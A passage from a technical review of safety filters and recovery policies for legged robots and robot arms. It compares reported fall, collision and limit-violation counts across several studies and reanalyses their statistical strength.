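Nguyen and colleagues present the hardware comparison as rough because nobody can repeat a hand-applied pull exactly. Their larger comparison ran in simulation, with 1,000 rounds per pairing. Under random pushes, the robot stayed up in 84% to 89% of rounds with the gameplay filter and in 86% with the critic filter. They then trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the gameplay filter. Against it, the robot stayed up in only 3% of rounds with that filter and in 10% with the critic filter. The gameplay filter did better in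 a separate simulated test, but its advantage over the critic filter is less certain than the terrain runs suggest.

A preprint from May 2024 gave the same counts of safe runs on the S40. The published version adds a second robot, the Unitree Go2, for which the group retrained the filter with the same settings and added only a contact signal from each foot. The Go2 also has a walking controller from its manufacturer, which provides a much stronger comparison than the hand-written gait:

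| Unitree Go2, rope test on hardware | Runs without a fall | Lowest peak force in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gait with gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | 104.4 N |
| Hand-written gait, no filter | 0 of 10 | 15.3 N |
| Manufacturer's controller, no filter | 7 of 10 | 94.3 N |

With the filter on, a fragile gait performed about as well as a good commercial controller. The people pulling the rope pulled somewhat harder on the filtered robot, with an average peak force of 42.4 N in successful runs, compared with 23.9 N for the manufacturer's controller. The table has no results for the filter running over the manufacturer's controller, so it is unclear how much the filter would help a robot that already walks well.

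### How much ten runs can establish

Ten successes in ten terrain runs support, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 74%. A robot with a 74% chance of success per run would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The robot might therefore still fall in a quarter of such runs. To support a success rate above 99% with the same confidence, the group would need 299 runs without a fall.

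Comparisons between two sets of ten runs are also uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the rope test on the S40, the robot completed 7 runs with the gameplay filter and 4 with the critic filter, or 11 of 20 in all. If the choice of filter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 37% of the time. The same calculation for the main hardware comparisons gives these two-sided p-values:

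| Comparison | Runs without a fall | p |
|---|---|---|
| S40, rope: gameplay filter and no filter | 7 and 0 of 10 | 0.003 |
| S40, rope: critic filter and no filter | 4 and 0 of 10 | 0.09 |
| S40, rope: gameplay filter and critic filter | 7 and 4 of 10 | 0.37 |
| S40, terrain: gameplay filter and either alternative | 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Go2, rope: filtered gait and manufacturer's controller | 8 and 7 of 10 | 1.0 |

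The gameplay filter clearly prevented falls when the robot was pulled while using the hand-written gait. The terrain result is weaker evidence because its p-value of 0.03 comes from one of several comparisons. The rope runs do not establish that the gameplay filter is better than the critic filter. If their true success rates were 70% and 40%, researchers would need 40 to 50 runs with each filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

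Counting single pulls instead of whole runs gives a p-value of 0.02 for pulls up to about 55 N (33 of 35 against 10 of 15). But the test assumes independent trials, and pulls within one run share the same robot, operator and battery charge. The operator also chose the strength and timing of every pull.

An earlier method, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023), tried to build this kind of statistical statement into the design by combining a shield with a bound on the probability of failure in new environments. Nguyen and colleagues note that such a bound assumes developers can test the robot on a representative sample of the conditions it will meet. They also count the method among the legged-robot filters that rely on a simplified model of the robot, whereas their own filter simulates the full body.

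### Running fast between obstacles

The gameplay filter could not prevent collisions because it had no information about the robot's surroundings. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a learned task policy and a learned fallback to address collisions on the Unitree Go1 quadruped. They state that earlier quadrupeds with collision avoidance usually stayed below 1 m/s. In hardware tests with onboard sensing and computation, their robot peaked at 3.1 m/s. It averaged 2.1 m/s in a hall with fixed and moving obstacles and 1.5 m/s in a dim corridor with people walking.

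The task policy, which He and colleagues call the agile policy, learned to reach a goal quickly and received a penalty for each collision, so it avoids many obstacles by itself. A network reduces each depth camera image to 11 distances spread over a 90° field in front of the robot. The policy uses these distances and the robot's motion data to set the joint targets.

A separate value network predicts whether the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision. It obeys a rule much like the one in the gameplay filter but with the opposite sign, so negative values are safe:

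V(now) = max{ collision, min( distance to goal, V(next) ) }

The "collision" score is positive when the robot has collided, and the "distance to goal" score is positive when it is still away from its goal. The rule uses the next state that the agile policy would produce, with no maximum or minimum over commands, so V describes the future under that policy and not under the safest possible behaviour. This simplifies training. The group recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the finished policy, then fitted the network to them.

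When the collision score used as a label jumped from −1 to 1 at the moment of impact, the trained network missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. He et al. largely fixed this by adjusting the labels by hand so that the score rose gradually over the last ten steps before each impact.

When the predicted value rises to −0.05 or above, a recovery policy takes control. The program searches for a combination of forward, sideways and turning speeds that the value network rates as safe and that brings the robot closest to its goal over the next 0.05 seconds. The recovery policy then steers the robot toward those speeds as fast as it can, and may brake with the robot's knees on the ground. The search assumes that the robot will move at the chosen speeds, which is doubtful when its feet slip.

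### One filter for several controllers

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, object that this kind of assurance applies to only one policy. If developers retrain or replace the agile policy, they also have to retrain the value network and the safety controller. A poor agile policy can also make the value network too cautious, because the network predicts a crash wherever that policy would crash, even if a better policy could avoid it. Finally, *Agile But Safe* cannot detect when the floor is more slippery than it was in simulation.

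Their alternative computes the safety value function for the best possible behaviour, using a much simpler model of the robot. The model treats the quadruped as a car with three variables, two for position and one for heading:

- change in x = speed × cos(heading) + error
- change in y = speed × sin(heading) + error
- change in heading = turning rate + error

The error terms cover everything the model leaves out, such as slipping feet and a walking policy that follows its commands poorly. The filter assumes the worst errors within certain bounds. Because the model doesn't include the robot's legs, the filter can prevent collisions but can't detect an approaching fall.

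Because there are only three variables, Lin and colleagues could calculate the value function exactly on a grid of 100 × 100 × 60 points. They did this for 1,000 random layouts of round obstacles, each with its own error bounds, in about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. They then trained a network to reproduce the results from the robot's position and heading, the error bounds, and a scan of 100 distances in all directions. On the robot, the scan comes from a LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. The network can therefore produce a value function for a room it was not trained on.

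The robot estimates the error bounds as it walks. The program uses the simple model to predict the robot's current position from its position two seconds ago, then divides the difference between the predicted and actual positions by two seconds. If the robot is 0.6 m from its predicted position, the error is 0.3 m/s. The program collects these estimates over another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the average plus two standard deviations. With an average of 0.3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the bound is 0.5 m/s. A larger bound makes the filter intervene earlier.

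The network's output also has errors, so the filter keeps a margin. Lin and colleagues compared the output with the exact values at 10 million test points and found that it overestimated the safety value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases. The filter therefore intervenes when the value falls to 0.49 m rather than zero. It then solves a QP to find the speed and turning rate that are closest to the requested ones and keep the value from falling further under the worst assumed error. If no command can do this, the QP returns the one that violates the condition least, which keeps the robot under control, but the guarantee no longer applies.

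### The Go1 on dry and oiled floors

Lin and colleagues tested the filter on a Unitree Go1 in a course with walls and round obstacles. In half of the trials, an oil-soaked tarp covered the floor just before the first obstacle. They used five controllers, one of which was the agile policy from *Agile But Safe*. The other four combined one of two planners, which choose speed and direction, with one of two walking controllers, which move the legs. The sampling planner tries to avoid obstacles, while the naive planner heads straight for the goal. The walking controllers were Walk-These-Ways, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the manufacturer's model-based controller.

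The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs on the physical robot:

| Controller | Dry, no filter | Dry, filter on | Oiled, no filter | Oiled, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Sampling planner, learned walking | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Naive planner, learned walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Sampling planner, manufacturer's walking | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Naive planner, manufacturer's walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
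| All, out of 50 | 31 | 1 | 48 | 9 |

Three of the 100 filtered runs avoided a collision but did not reach the goal in time. All the other runs without a collision succeeded.

This is strong evidence that one filter can protect several controllers, including three with learned parts, without retraining. But the totals exaggerate the benefit for a sensible controller, because 20 of the 31 unfiltered collisions on the dry floor came from the naive planner, which walks into obstacles by design. The agile policy collided only once in ten unfiltered dry runs, which left the filter little room to improve on it. The oiled floor is a better test for that policy, which collided nine times without the filter and once with it.

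Lin and colleagues also ran the agile policy with its original recovery layer. The robot collided once in ten runs on the dry floor and eight times on the oiled floor, almost the same as with no safety layer. The difference between eight collisions and one is unlikely to be chance (two-sided Fisher p-value of about 0.005). The group observed that the original layer intervened too late when the robot drifted. For example, it did not allow for sliding when it set new speeds, whereas the newer filter estimated the drift and slowed the robot sooner.

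Lin and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on a course they designed with a hazard that their filter specifically addresses. The result supports their criticism of *Agile But Safe* on slippery ground, but it does not establish that the older method is worse in the conditions He and colleagues trained it for. On the dry floor, the two safety layers differed by a single collision.

The hardware table also leaves out how much the filter slowed the robot. The simulated trials give an indication, with 100 runs per condition. These are the results for the agile policy:

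| Agile policy, in simulation | Collision rate | Average speed in successful runs | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25% | 2.10 m/s | – |
| Original recovery layer | 20% | 2.03 m/s | 3% |
| New filter without the 0.49 m margin | 19% | 1.70 m/s | 28% |
| New filter without error estimation | 35% | 0.98 m/s | 62% |
| Complete new filter | 9% | 1.22 m/s | 59% |

The complete filter had the fewest collisions, but it intervened in more than half of the control steps and reduced the average speed by about 40%. The original layer hardly affected the speed. Without its margin, the new filter had about as many collisions as the original layer. Much of its advantage in these simulations therefore came from keeping a greater distance. A more cautious threshold in *Agile But Safe* might have narrowed the gap. Without error estimation, the new filter intervened slightly more often than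 the complete version, yet the robot collided more often than it did with no filter.

Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors larger than the estimated bounds, the delay before a change in the floor affects the estimate, and mistakes by the network. Their margin covers 99% of test points in simulated layouts, but they acknowledge that this figure may not hold in a real room with different shapes.

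The researchers also filmed the robot in harder situations but did not count successes over repeated runs. The filter prevented collisions when the robot was kicked on a slippery floor and when a person repeatedly tried to steer it into a pillar. The filter needed manual changes for narrow corridors because the network had trained on scattered round obstacles, never on walls, and can be so conservative that a robot stops in a tight space. The researchers ignored all LiDAR readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot and removed the 0.49 m margin, so the corridor videos show a less protective filter than the one in the counted trials.

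## Counting limit violations under online optimisation

The filters in the quadruped trials aimed to prevent falls and collisions with obstacles. Muraccioli and colleagues built a filter, Acc-CBF-QP, that also protects individual joints. It recalculates every joint's torque hundreds of times a second to keep the robot within its joint position, speed and torque limits and to stop its parts from hitting each other. A robot can break such limits many times a minute without falling, so even a short hardware run can produce hundreds of violations.

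### One optimisation for every limit

A single QP can enforce all these limits only if each is linear in the quantity it solves for. Muraccioli and colleagues chose the joint accelerations. The CBF rules for speed and position already set bounds on acceleration, and the rule for the gap between two body parts has the same form as the position rule. Torque limits fit in through the robot's equation of motion:

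torque = M × acceleration + speed and gravity terms − external torque

Here M is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate and how moving one joint loads the others. At any instant the other terms have fixed values, so a limit on torque is also a linear limit on acceleration. The external torque includes the ground pushing on the feet. The H1 humanoid has no force sensors, so the program estimates the external torque from the robot's motion.

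The QP also needs a definition of which permitted command is "closest" to the policy's request. Muraccioli and colleagues compared two definitions. The torque version minimises the change to the requested torques, and the acceleration version minimises the change to the accelerations those torques would cause.

Suppose two joints both swing a hand towards the robot's body, and the collision rule requires their combined acceleration to fall by 10 rad/s². One joint has an inertia of 0.1 kg m² and the other 1 kg m². The torque version reduces the light joint's acceleration by 9.9 rad/s² and the heavy joint's by 0.1 rad/s², which changes their torques by about 1 Nm and 0.1 Nm. The acceleration version reduces each joint's acceleration by 5 rad/s², which changes their torques by 0.5 Nm and 5 Nm. The acceleration version spreads the change in motion more evenly, but it needs larger torque changes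 and relies more on accurate inertia values. When no limit is active, both versions return the policy's torques unchanged.

### One minute on a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues trained the H1's walking policy with CaT, using limits on joint position, torque and ankle collisions. The filter enforced the same limits and added joint speed and other self-collisions. The policy moved only the legs, and the commanded velocity was zero, although the robot drifted instead of standing still. The group ran each controller for about a minute on the robot and in simulation. The table gives violations per second across all joints, with the simulated figure in brackets:

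| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Joint speed | 1.05 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |
| Self-collision | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 10.04 (3.14) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |

Without the filter, the robot exceeded its torque limits about 540 times a minute on hardware, almost three times as often as in simulation, even though the policy had been trained to respect them. With either version of the filter, it never exceeded them, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But clipping each torque at its limit would also keep the commanded torques in range, and the group tested clipping only in simulation, so the hardware result does not show that enforcing torque limits requires a QP.

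The evidence on joint speed is much weaker. The rates correspond to about 63 violations over a minute for the policy alone, 48 with the torque version and 79 with the acceleration version. Even if every violation were independent, chance would produce differences this large more than one time in ten. The run therefore does not establish that either version changed the number of speed violations, the only kind left. The published 92% reduction in total violations with the torque version comes almost entirely from fewer torque violations.

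No controller broke a speed limit in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that the violations on the real robot came from a lag in the estimate of external torque when a foot strikes the ground, and from errors in the robot model, whose mass was initially wrong by more than 8 kg. The policy was trained without a speed limit, so its 1.05 violations per second are not a failure of CaT.

A rate of ten violations a second may also be less serious than it sounds. The group does not state whether a violation that lasts several control steps counts once or several times. If each joint counts separately at each step, 19 joints at 400 Hz give 7,600 readings a second, and the 8.97 torque violations are about 0.12% of them. Kim and colleagues measured 0.2% on the quadruped Raibo and considered it well within budget.

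On hardware, the torque version also made smaller torque corrections, averaging 2.6 Nm compared with 12.4 Nm for the acceleration version. The acceleration version kept accelerations 14% closer to the requested ones in simulation, but less than 1% closer on the robot. Each version took about 0.35 milliseconds per control step, out of the 2.5 available at 400 Hz.

### An arm in an unfamiliar pose

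The second robot was the Kinova Gen3 arm, running a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints to reach for targets. Muraccioli and colleagues first checked whether the filter disturbs movements that are already safe. The arm moved back and forth ten times between two targets 20 cm apart. Its path varied slightly from cycle to cycle even without the filter, and statistical tests put any extra deviation with the filter at 0.5 mm or less.

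The group then replaced the starting pose used in training with the manufacturer's default. Without the filter, the fourth joint passed its position limit and the built-in protection shut the arm down. With either version of the filter, the joint stayed within its range and the arm kept working.

The comparison is clear because the policy and pose were the same and only the filter changed. However, the evidence is one plotted movement per controller, with no count of repeated attempts. The built-in shutdown also protected the arm in the unfiltered run, so the filter's demonstrated benefit was letting the arm continue its task.

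### Survival times from simulation

A filter that changes leg torques might upset a robot's balance. Muraccioli and colleagues tested this only in simulation, running 200 trials per controller with matched starting conditions. Each trial ended after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot fell or exceeded a limit by a set amount, such as 1° for a joint angle.

In the first test, the robot received a high-speed command on flat ground. Every unfiltered trial ended in a violation, after a median of 2.59 seconds, with 84% ending at a joint limit and 16% in a collision between body parts. Clipping the torques made no difference. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall rather than a violation, after a median of 3.10 seconds for the torque version and 2.96 seconds for the acceleration version.

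Muraccioli and colleagues describe this as surviving about 20% longer, but the gain depends on when a trial is stopped. When they let the unfiltered robot continue after a violation, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one. The filter replaced limit violations with falls without keeping the robot upright for longer. This may be a worse outcome for a humanoid, since a fall can do more damage than a joint exceeding its limit by 1°.

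On uneven ground, the median survival time was 10 to 11 seconds both with and without the filter. Joint violations ended 79% of the unfiltered trials, while falls ended 42% to 53% of the filtered ones. In some filtered trials, the QP had no solution and a fallback controller took over.

### A hexapod with ranked constraints

When limits conflict with the task, somebody has to decide which comes first. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, set an explicit order for a six-legged robot of about 30 kg with 18 joints. The policy outputs target joint angles, and an optimiser solves for accelerations, ground forces and torques together. It works through four levels, each of which can use only the freedom left by the levels above it:

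1. Obey the equations of motion and keep torques and joint angles within their limits.
2. Follow the joint angles requested by the policy.
3. Keep the standing feet from slipping and the ground forces within what the terrain can support.
4. Keep the body steady.

The policy therefore ranks below torque limits but above the rule against slipping. The optimiser left out the two lowest levels during training, and developers can add or adjust them on the robot without retraining. A separate network estimates ground friction as the robot walks.

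Wang and colleagues counted hazards in simulation only, over ten trials on a 20° slope and ten on stairs with 12 cm steps. They compared their method with a hand-designed controller under the same constraints and with two learned policies without constraints:

| Simulated controller | Slips over 4 cm | Joint collisions | Torques over 20 Nm | Success on slope | Success on stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
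| Hand-designed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | Failed |
| Basic learned policy | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100% | Failed |
| Adaptive learned policy | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned policy with optimiser | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The combined method had 3 hazards, against 14 for each unconstrained policy. The hand-designed controller had 2, but it could not climb the stairs. The learned controllers differ in policy as well as in whether they use an optimiser, so the table does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

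For the hardware test, the group covered foam padding with oiled plastic film, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and commanded 1 m/s. With the optimiser, the robot reached that speed within 0.3 seconds and recorded no joint collisions or excess torque. With the same policy and an ordinary PD controller instead, the robot took a second to reach that speed. After about eight seconds it slipped badly, exceeded its torque limit and had joint collisions. These results come from one plotted run per controller. The policy had trained with the optimiser, so switching to a PD controller may itself have made the robot less stable.

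Wang and colleagues also tested the robot on an ice rink, in deep snow and on stairs, but they do not report the number of attempts or failures for these outdoor trials.

### Learning the robot's errors from six minutes of walking

The optimisers for the H1 and the hexapod depend on a detailed model of the robot. For collision avoidance, *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as CBF-RL, instead uses a very simple model and a network trained to predict that model's errors. Its filter adjusts the forward, sideways and turning speeds sent to a humanoid's walking controller, but does not enforce limits on joints or torques.

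The simple model assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded speeds. To learn how far this is from the truth, the group recorded about six minutes of walking on a Unitree G1 for each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and one trained by reinforcement learning. The network learned to generate likely errors from the last four states and commands. The program uses its predictions twice. It first subtracts the average error from the command, so that the robot follows the intended velocity more closely. It then makes the smallest further change that satisfies

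expected h at the next step ≥ α × current h

where h is the CBF and α is a number between 0 and 1. If h is 1 and α is 0.9, the expected value one step later must be at least 0.9. The program subtracts a margin from the prediction that grows with the spread of the errors. Lin and colleagues' quadruped filter also corrected for a simple model, but it estimated worst-case errors from the last few seconds of walking instead of learning them beforehand.

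The user chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, and the program calculates the α that achieves it. Yang and colleagues extend the guarantee to a longer walk by adding up the probabilities for successive periods. In their simulation, each period was ten steps of 0.01 seconds, so if a user allows a 1% risk per period, the bound reaches 100% after 10 seconds and no longer guarantees anything. The proof also covers only one obstacle and assumes that the errors have known bounds.

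Yang and colleagues report violation percentages only for the simulation, which replaced the humanoid with a moving point subject to random disturbances. Over 100 runs, the point broke the limit less often than the chosen risk allowed. In the indoor hardware trials, the robot made contact with obstacles when it followed a planned path alone. A standard CBF filter without the learned errors either let the robot collide or almost doubled its travel time. With SHIELD, the robot passed the obstacles without contact. It also avoided pedestrians outdoors. The paper does not report the number of runs, collisions or successes for any of the hardware trials.

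Outcome counts are still rare in papers on the G1. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter instead of a QP, reports only qualitative demonstrations on the robot.

### Preparing the policy for its filter

Morton and colleagues found that the simulated TWIST2 policy caused self-collisions even when a filter corrected the reference movement, so they added a second filter after the policy to correct its torques. The simulated robot was in violation in 37.6% of frames without a filter, 8.5% with only the first, 0.35% with only the second and 0.02% with both.

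Morton and colleagues then had a physical G1 make a fast chopping movement under a constraint meant to keep its hand above a table. They ran it with no filter, with each filter alone and with both. With the torque filter alone, which had almost eliminated violations in simulation, the hand still went slightly past the limit when it moved fast. With both filters, it stayed within bounds. They show this in a plot and give no counts.

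They also warned that torque corrections could push a policy into states that did not occur in training. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on the same robot model. If the reference movement passes through an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back. The growing distance from the reference counts as an error, so the policy pushes harder, which can make the whole body oscillate.

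CoFiT addresses this by continuing to train the policy in simulation with the filter on. The policy receives a description of the nearest constraint, including which commands would move the robot away from it, and a record of recent corrections. As in CBF-RL, the policy also loses reward when the filter has to correct its commands.

In the hardware test, a G1 reached towards a basketball along a path that entered the forbidden zone around it. Motion-capture cameras located the ball and the robot's pelvis. Mohnot and colleagues ran ten trials each with two policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, and compared CoFiT with an equivalent policy that had continued training without the filter. The filter was on in every trial:

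| Policy on hardware | Time in violation | Average position error | Trials stopped by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 with CoFiT | 8.1% | 7.6 cm | 0 of 10 |
| TWIST2 without CoFiT | 46.9% | 9.4 cm | 5 of 10 |
| SONIC with CoFiT | 5.2% | 12.2 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC without CoFiT | 7.6% | 5.5 cm | 0 of 10 |

Operators stopped the five TWIST2 trials because the robot thrashed violently. The difference between five stops and none is unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided Fisher test, p ≈ 0.03). The evidence for SONIC is weaker. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference in violation time, and CoFiT more than doubled the position error.

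No trial ran with the filter off, so the table does not show how many violations the filter prevented or whether the thrashing would have occurred without it. The hardware comparison also omits a policy trained with the filter but without CoFiT's other additions. In simulation, on a wider set of scenes, TWIST2 trained that way was in violation 19.3% of the time, compared with 23.8% when trained without the filter and 1.7% with CoFiT.

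## Quadrupeds that keep learning on the robot behind a recovery policy

In the tests so far, developers finished training the policy before they counted falls or violations. A robot can also learn on its own hardware, which avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it falls often while its policy is untrained. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained a small quadruped called Minitaur this way, warns that falls quickly damage the hardware.

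Several groups have therefore added a recovery policy, a fallback controller that takes over when the robot is in danger and later returns control to the learning policy. Training logs from these robots show whether the recovery policy keeps the robot safe while the learning policy is still changing. The most direct measure is the number of falls per hour of training.

### Earlier training runs on hardware

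Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur without a recovery policy. They used a constraint on torso tilt, with limits of 15° in pitch and 30° in roll, and alternated between forward and backward walking to keep the robot inside a 5 by 2 metre area. Two of three training runs, each about 1.5 hours long, needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets, compared with hundreds in the 2018 study. These figures count human help, not falls, and each reset after a fall took more than 12 seconds.

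Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tested a separate recovery policy on a physical arm in *Recovery RL*. A safety critic, similar to the cost critics used in constrained training, estimates the risk of each command the task policy proposes. Risk here is the expected discounted cost, with each violation assigned a cost of 1. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. On the arm, the discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision certain to happen in five steps therefore has a risk of 0.55⁵, just over the threshold, while one six steps away has a risk of 0.03. With an accurate critic, the recovery policy would take over no more than five steps before a collision.

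The arm was a da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. It had to learn from camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Before this training began, the group deliberately steered the arm towards the obstacles to collect 6,000 steps of data for the safety layer. Violations occurred in 649 of those steps, and the later count does not include them.

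Thananjeyan and colleagues trained each method, including a version with no constraint, three times on the arm. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. All its violations on this task happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so they occurred because the critic did not detect the danger. But in most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred.

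### A learner, a recovery policy and two rules for switching

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this design to a quadruped in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. The team, from Google and Princeton, is separate from the CBF-RL team. It avoided a learned critic because one trained in simulation may misjudge the risk on the real robot.

The learner policy sets features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency and where the feet land. A model predictive controller (MPC), which uses a model of the robot to plan a short stretch of motion, turns these settings into joint torques. The robot therefore has a working walking controller even before the learner is trained.

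On the test robot, a Unitree A1, the recovery policy takes over as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- The body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- Roll or pitch exceeds about 15°.
- Sideways speed exceeds 0.5 m/s.
- The roll rate exceeds about 29° per second.

This trigger only compares the robot's state with fixed thresholds, so it needs no model. The rule for handing control back uses a simplified model of the body's position, orientation and speed to predict the next few steps if the learner resumed control. If any predicted state would set off the trigger again, the recovery policy stays in control. Without this check, control could switch rapidly back and forth when the robot's state is near a threshold.

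In simulation, the recovery policy was a neural network trained to bring the robot to a stable standstill after random pushes. For the A1, Yang and colleagues instead chose an MPC controller tuned in simulation. It worked better than the network on the robot, possibly because it had fewer parameters to tune. They also adjusted the trigger thresholds on the A1 while a random policy drove it. The published fall counts cover only the training runs, so they would exclude any falls during this adjustment.

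The look-ahead required too much computation for the A1, so each recovery lasted one second. The hardware trials therefore tested the trigger and the recovery controller, but not the model-based rule for handing control back. They also did not test the accompanying theory, which assumes linear dynamics and describes how model errors affect performance.

### The simulated reduction in falls

The 48.6% reduction in falls comes from simulation and is an average over comparison methods and four tasks on a Unitree Laikago, a 24 kg quadruped. The tasks were walking with little energy, walking with the feet close together (the "catwalk"), balancing on two diagonal legs, and pacing, in which the legs on each side move together.

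Yang and colleagues also varied the look-ahead on the simulated catwalk task:

| Simulated catwalk | Falls in training | Steps under recovery | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 s | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 s (default) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 s | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

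Without the look-ahead, the robot fell only 9% less often than with Recovery RL, although it spent far fewer steps under recovery. Most of the reduction in falls required a look-ahead of at least 0.16 seconds, which the A1 did not have. The fixed one-second recovery may have served a similar purpose, but the simulated comparison does not include it. The 48.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the hardware version reduced falls.

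Tighter trigger thresholds had a similar drawback. The strictest set reduced falls from 335 to 275 but more than halved the reward, because the learner had less chance to practise.

### Training on the Unitree A1

These are the hardware results:

| Task on the A1 | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | From 20% to near 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
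| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at the first update | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps on two legs |

In the Google blog post *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) reports exactly four falls for the two-leg task. The learner had first trained for this task in simulation, while the other two policies started from scratch on the robot. Before further training, the simulation-trained policy managed two jumps according to the paper, but one according to the blog post.

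The three training times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's abstract gives 115. The time for the efficient gait excludes battery changes and automatic returns to the starting position, which may explain the difference. Based on the 102-minute total, the robot fell about 2.4 times per hour overall. It did not fall in 74 minutes of walking, but fell about 8.6 times per hour while balancing on two legs.

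The recovery controller controlled most of the steps in the balancing task, while the learner controlled 17.5% at first and 32.5% at the end. A safety layer can therefore score well on falls per hour simply because it rarely lets the learner act. In the first catwalk update on the A1, neither Recovery RL nor the new method caused any falls, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps under Recovery RL and 6.8% under the new method. The new method therefore interfered less, but this comparison does not show that it was safer.

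### A student with a physics-based teacher

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, also combined a learner with a fallback controller on an A1, but their fallback computes a new control law each time it takes over. The student is a neural network that learns by reinforcement, and the teacher is the fallback controller, derived from a physical model of the robot. A trigger monitors the robot's state and switches control between the two.

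Mao and colleagues defined safety as keeping the forward speed within 0.6 m/s of the commanded speed and the body height within 12 cm of its target. The teacher takes over at a fixed fraction of these limits, which leaves a buffer for delays. With a fraction of 0.6, it takes over when the height is off by 7.2 cm or the speed by 0.36 m/s.

The teacher then proceeds in four steps.

1. It updates a linear model of the body's motion using the latest measurements.
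2. It sets a temporary goal that reduces every deviation to 30% of its current size, so a height error of 7.2 cm would shrink to about 2.2 cm.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a control law that moves the robot towards this goal within the limits on state and command.
4. It applies this law until the robot is back inside the student's region.

Mao and colleagues proved that the teacher keeps the robot safe if the error in its model stays within a known bound and the settings meet certain conditions. The published settings for the real robot do not meet all of these conditions. One is that the region the proof covers around the temporary goal must include the point where the teacher takes over. One passage puts that point at 0.6 of the safety limit, but the region reaches only 0.48. Another puts it at 0.3, which meets this condition but breaks a second one, needed to ensure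 that the robot returns to the student's region. One of the values may be a misprint, but the proof does not guarantee this robot's safety with either.

The student trained in simulation at a commanded speed of 0.6 m/s, then continued to learn indoors on the A1 at 0.35 m/s for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes in total. Mao and colleagues also ran a policy trained by an earlier method, Phy-DRL, once unchanged and once with further learning on the robot. Real-DRL kept the robot within the safety limits, but neither version of the Phy-DRL policy did. They support this result with a plot of height against forward speed and a video, but give no count of falls. Further videos show the robot coping with kicks, pushes, a falling load of about 1.8 kg and faults in its computer system.

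The comparison with other fallback methods on rough, icy ground used a simulated Unitree Go2. Real-DRL and the teacher alone reached the goal without a fall or collision, while four other methods failed. Real-DRL took 45 seconds and the teacher alone took 56, so in this case learning made an already safe controller faster. The student had trained for 4,500 simulated episodes, compared with 20 on the physical robot.

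### Learning from another controller's actions

When the recovery policy takes over, the learner receives data about a movement it did not choose. The simplest response is to treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, so Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the command the task policy had proposed instead of the one the robot executed. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task in simulation. Yang and colleagues also stored the proposed command, and they subtracted 1 from the reward at each recovery step, which taught the learner to avoid triggering the recovery policy.

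Real-DRL instead stores the teacher's actual commands as examples for the student. The closer the robot is to a safety limit, the more of these examples go into each training batch.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that mixing data from two controllers biases algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the policy being updated chose every action. They include Yang and colleagues' method in this criticism. They instead use the rewards from the whole run but update the policy only for the steps that the learner controlled. They prove that this removes the bias when the recovery policy is fixed and takes over in a fixed set of states.

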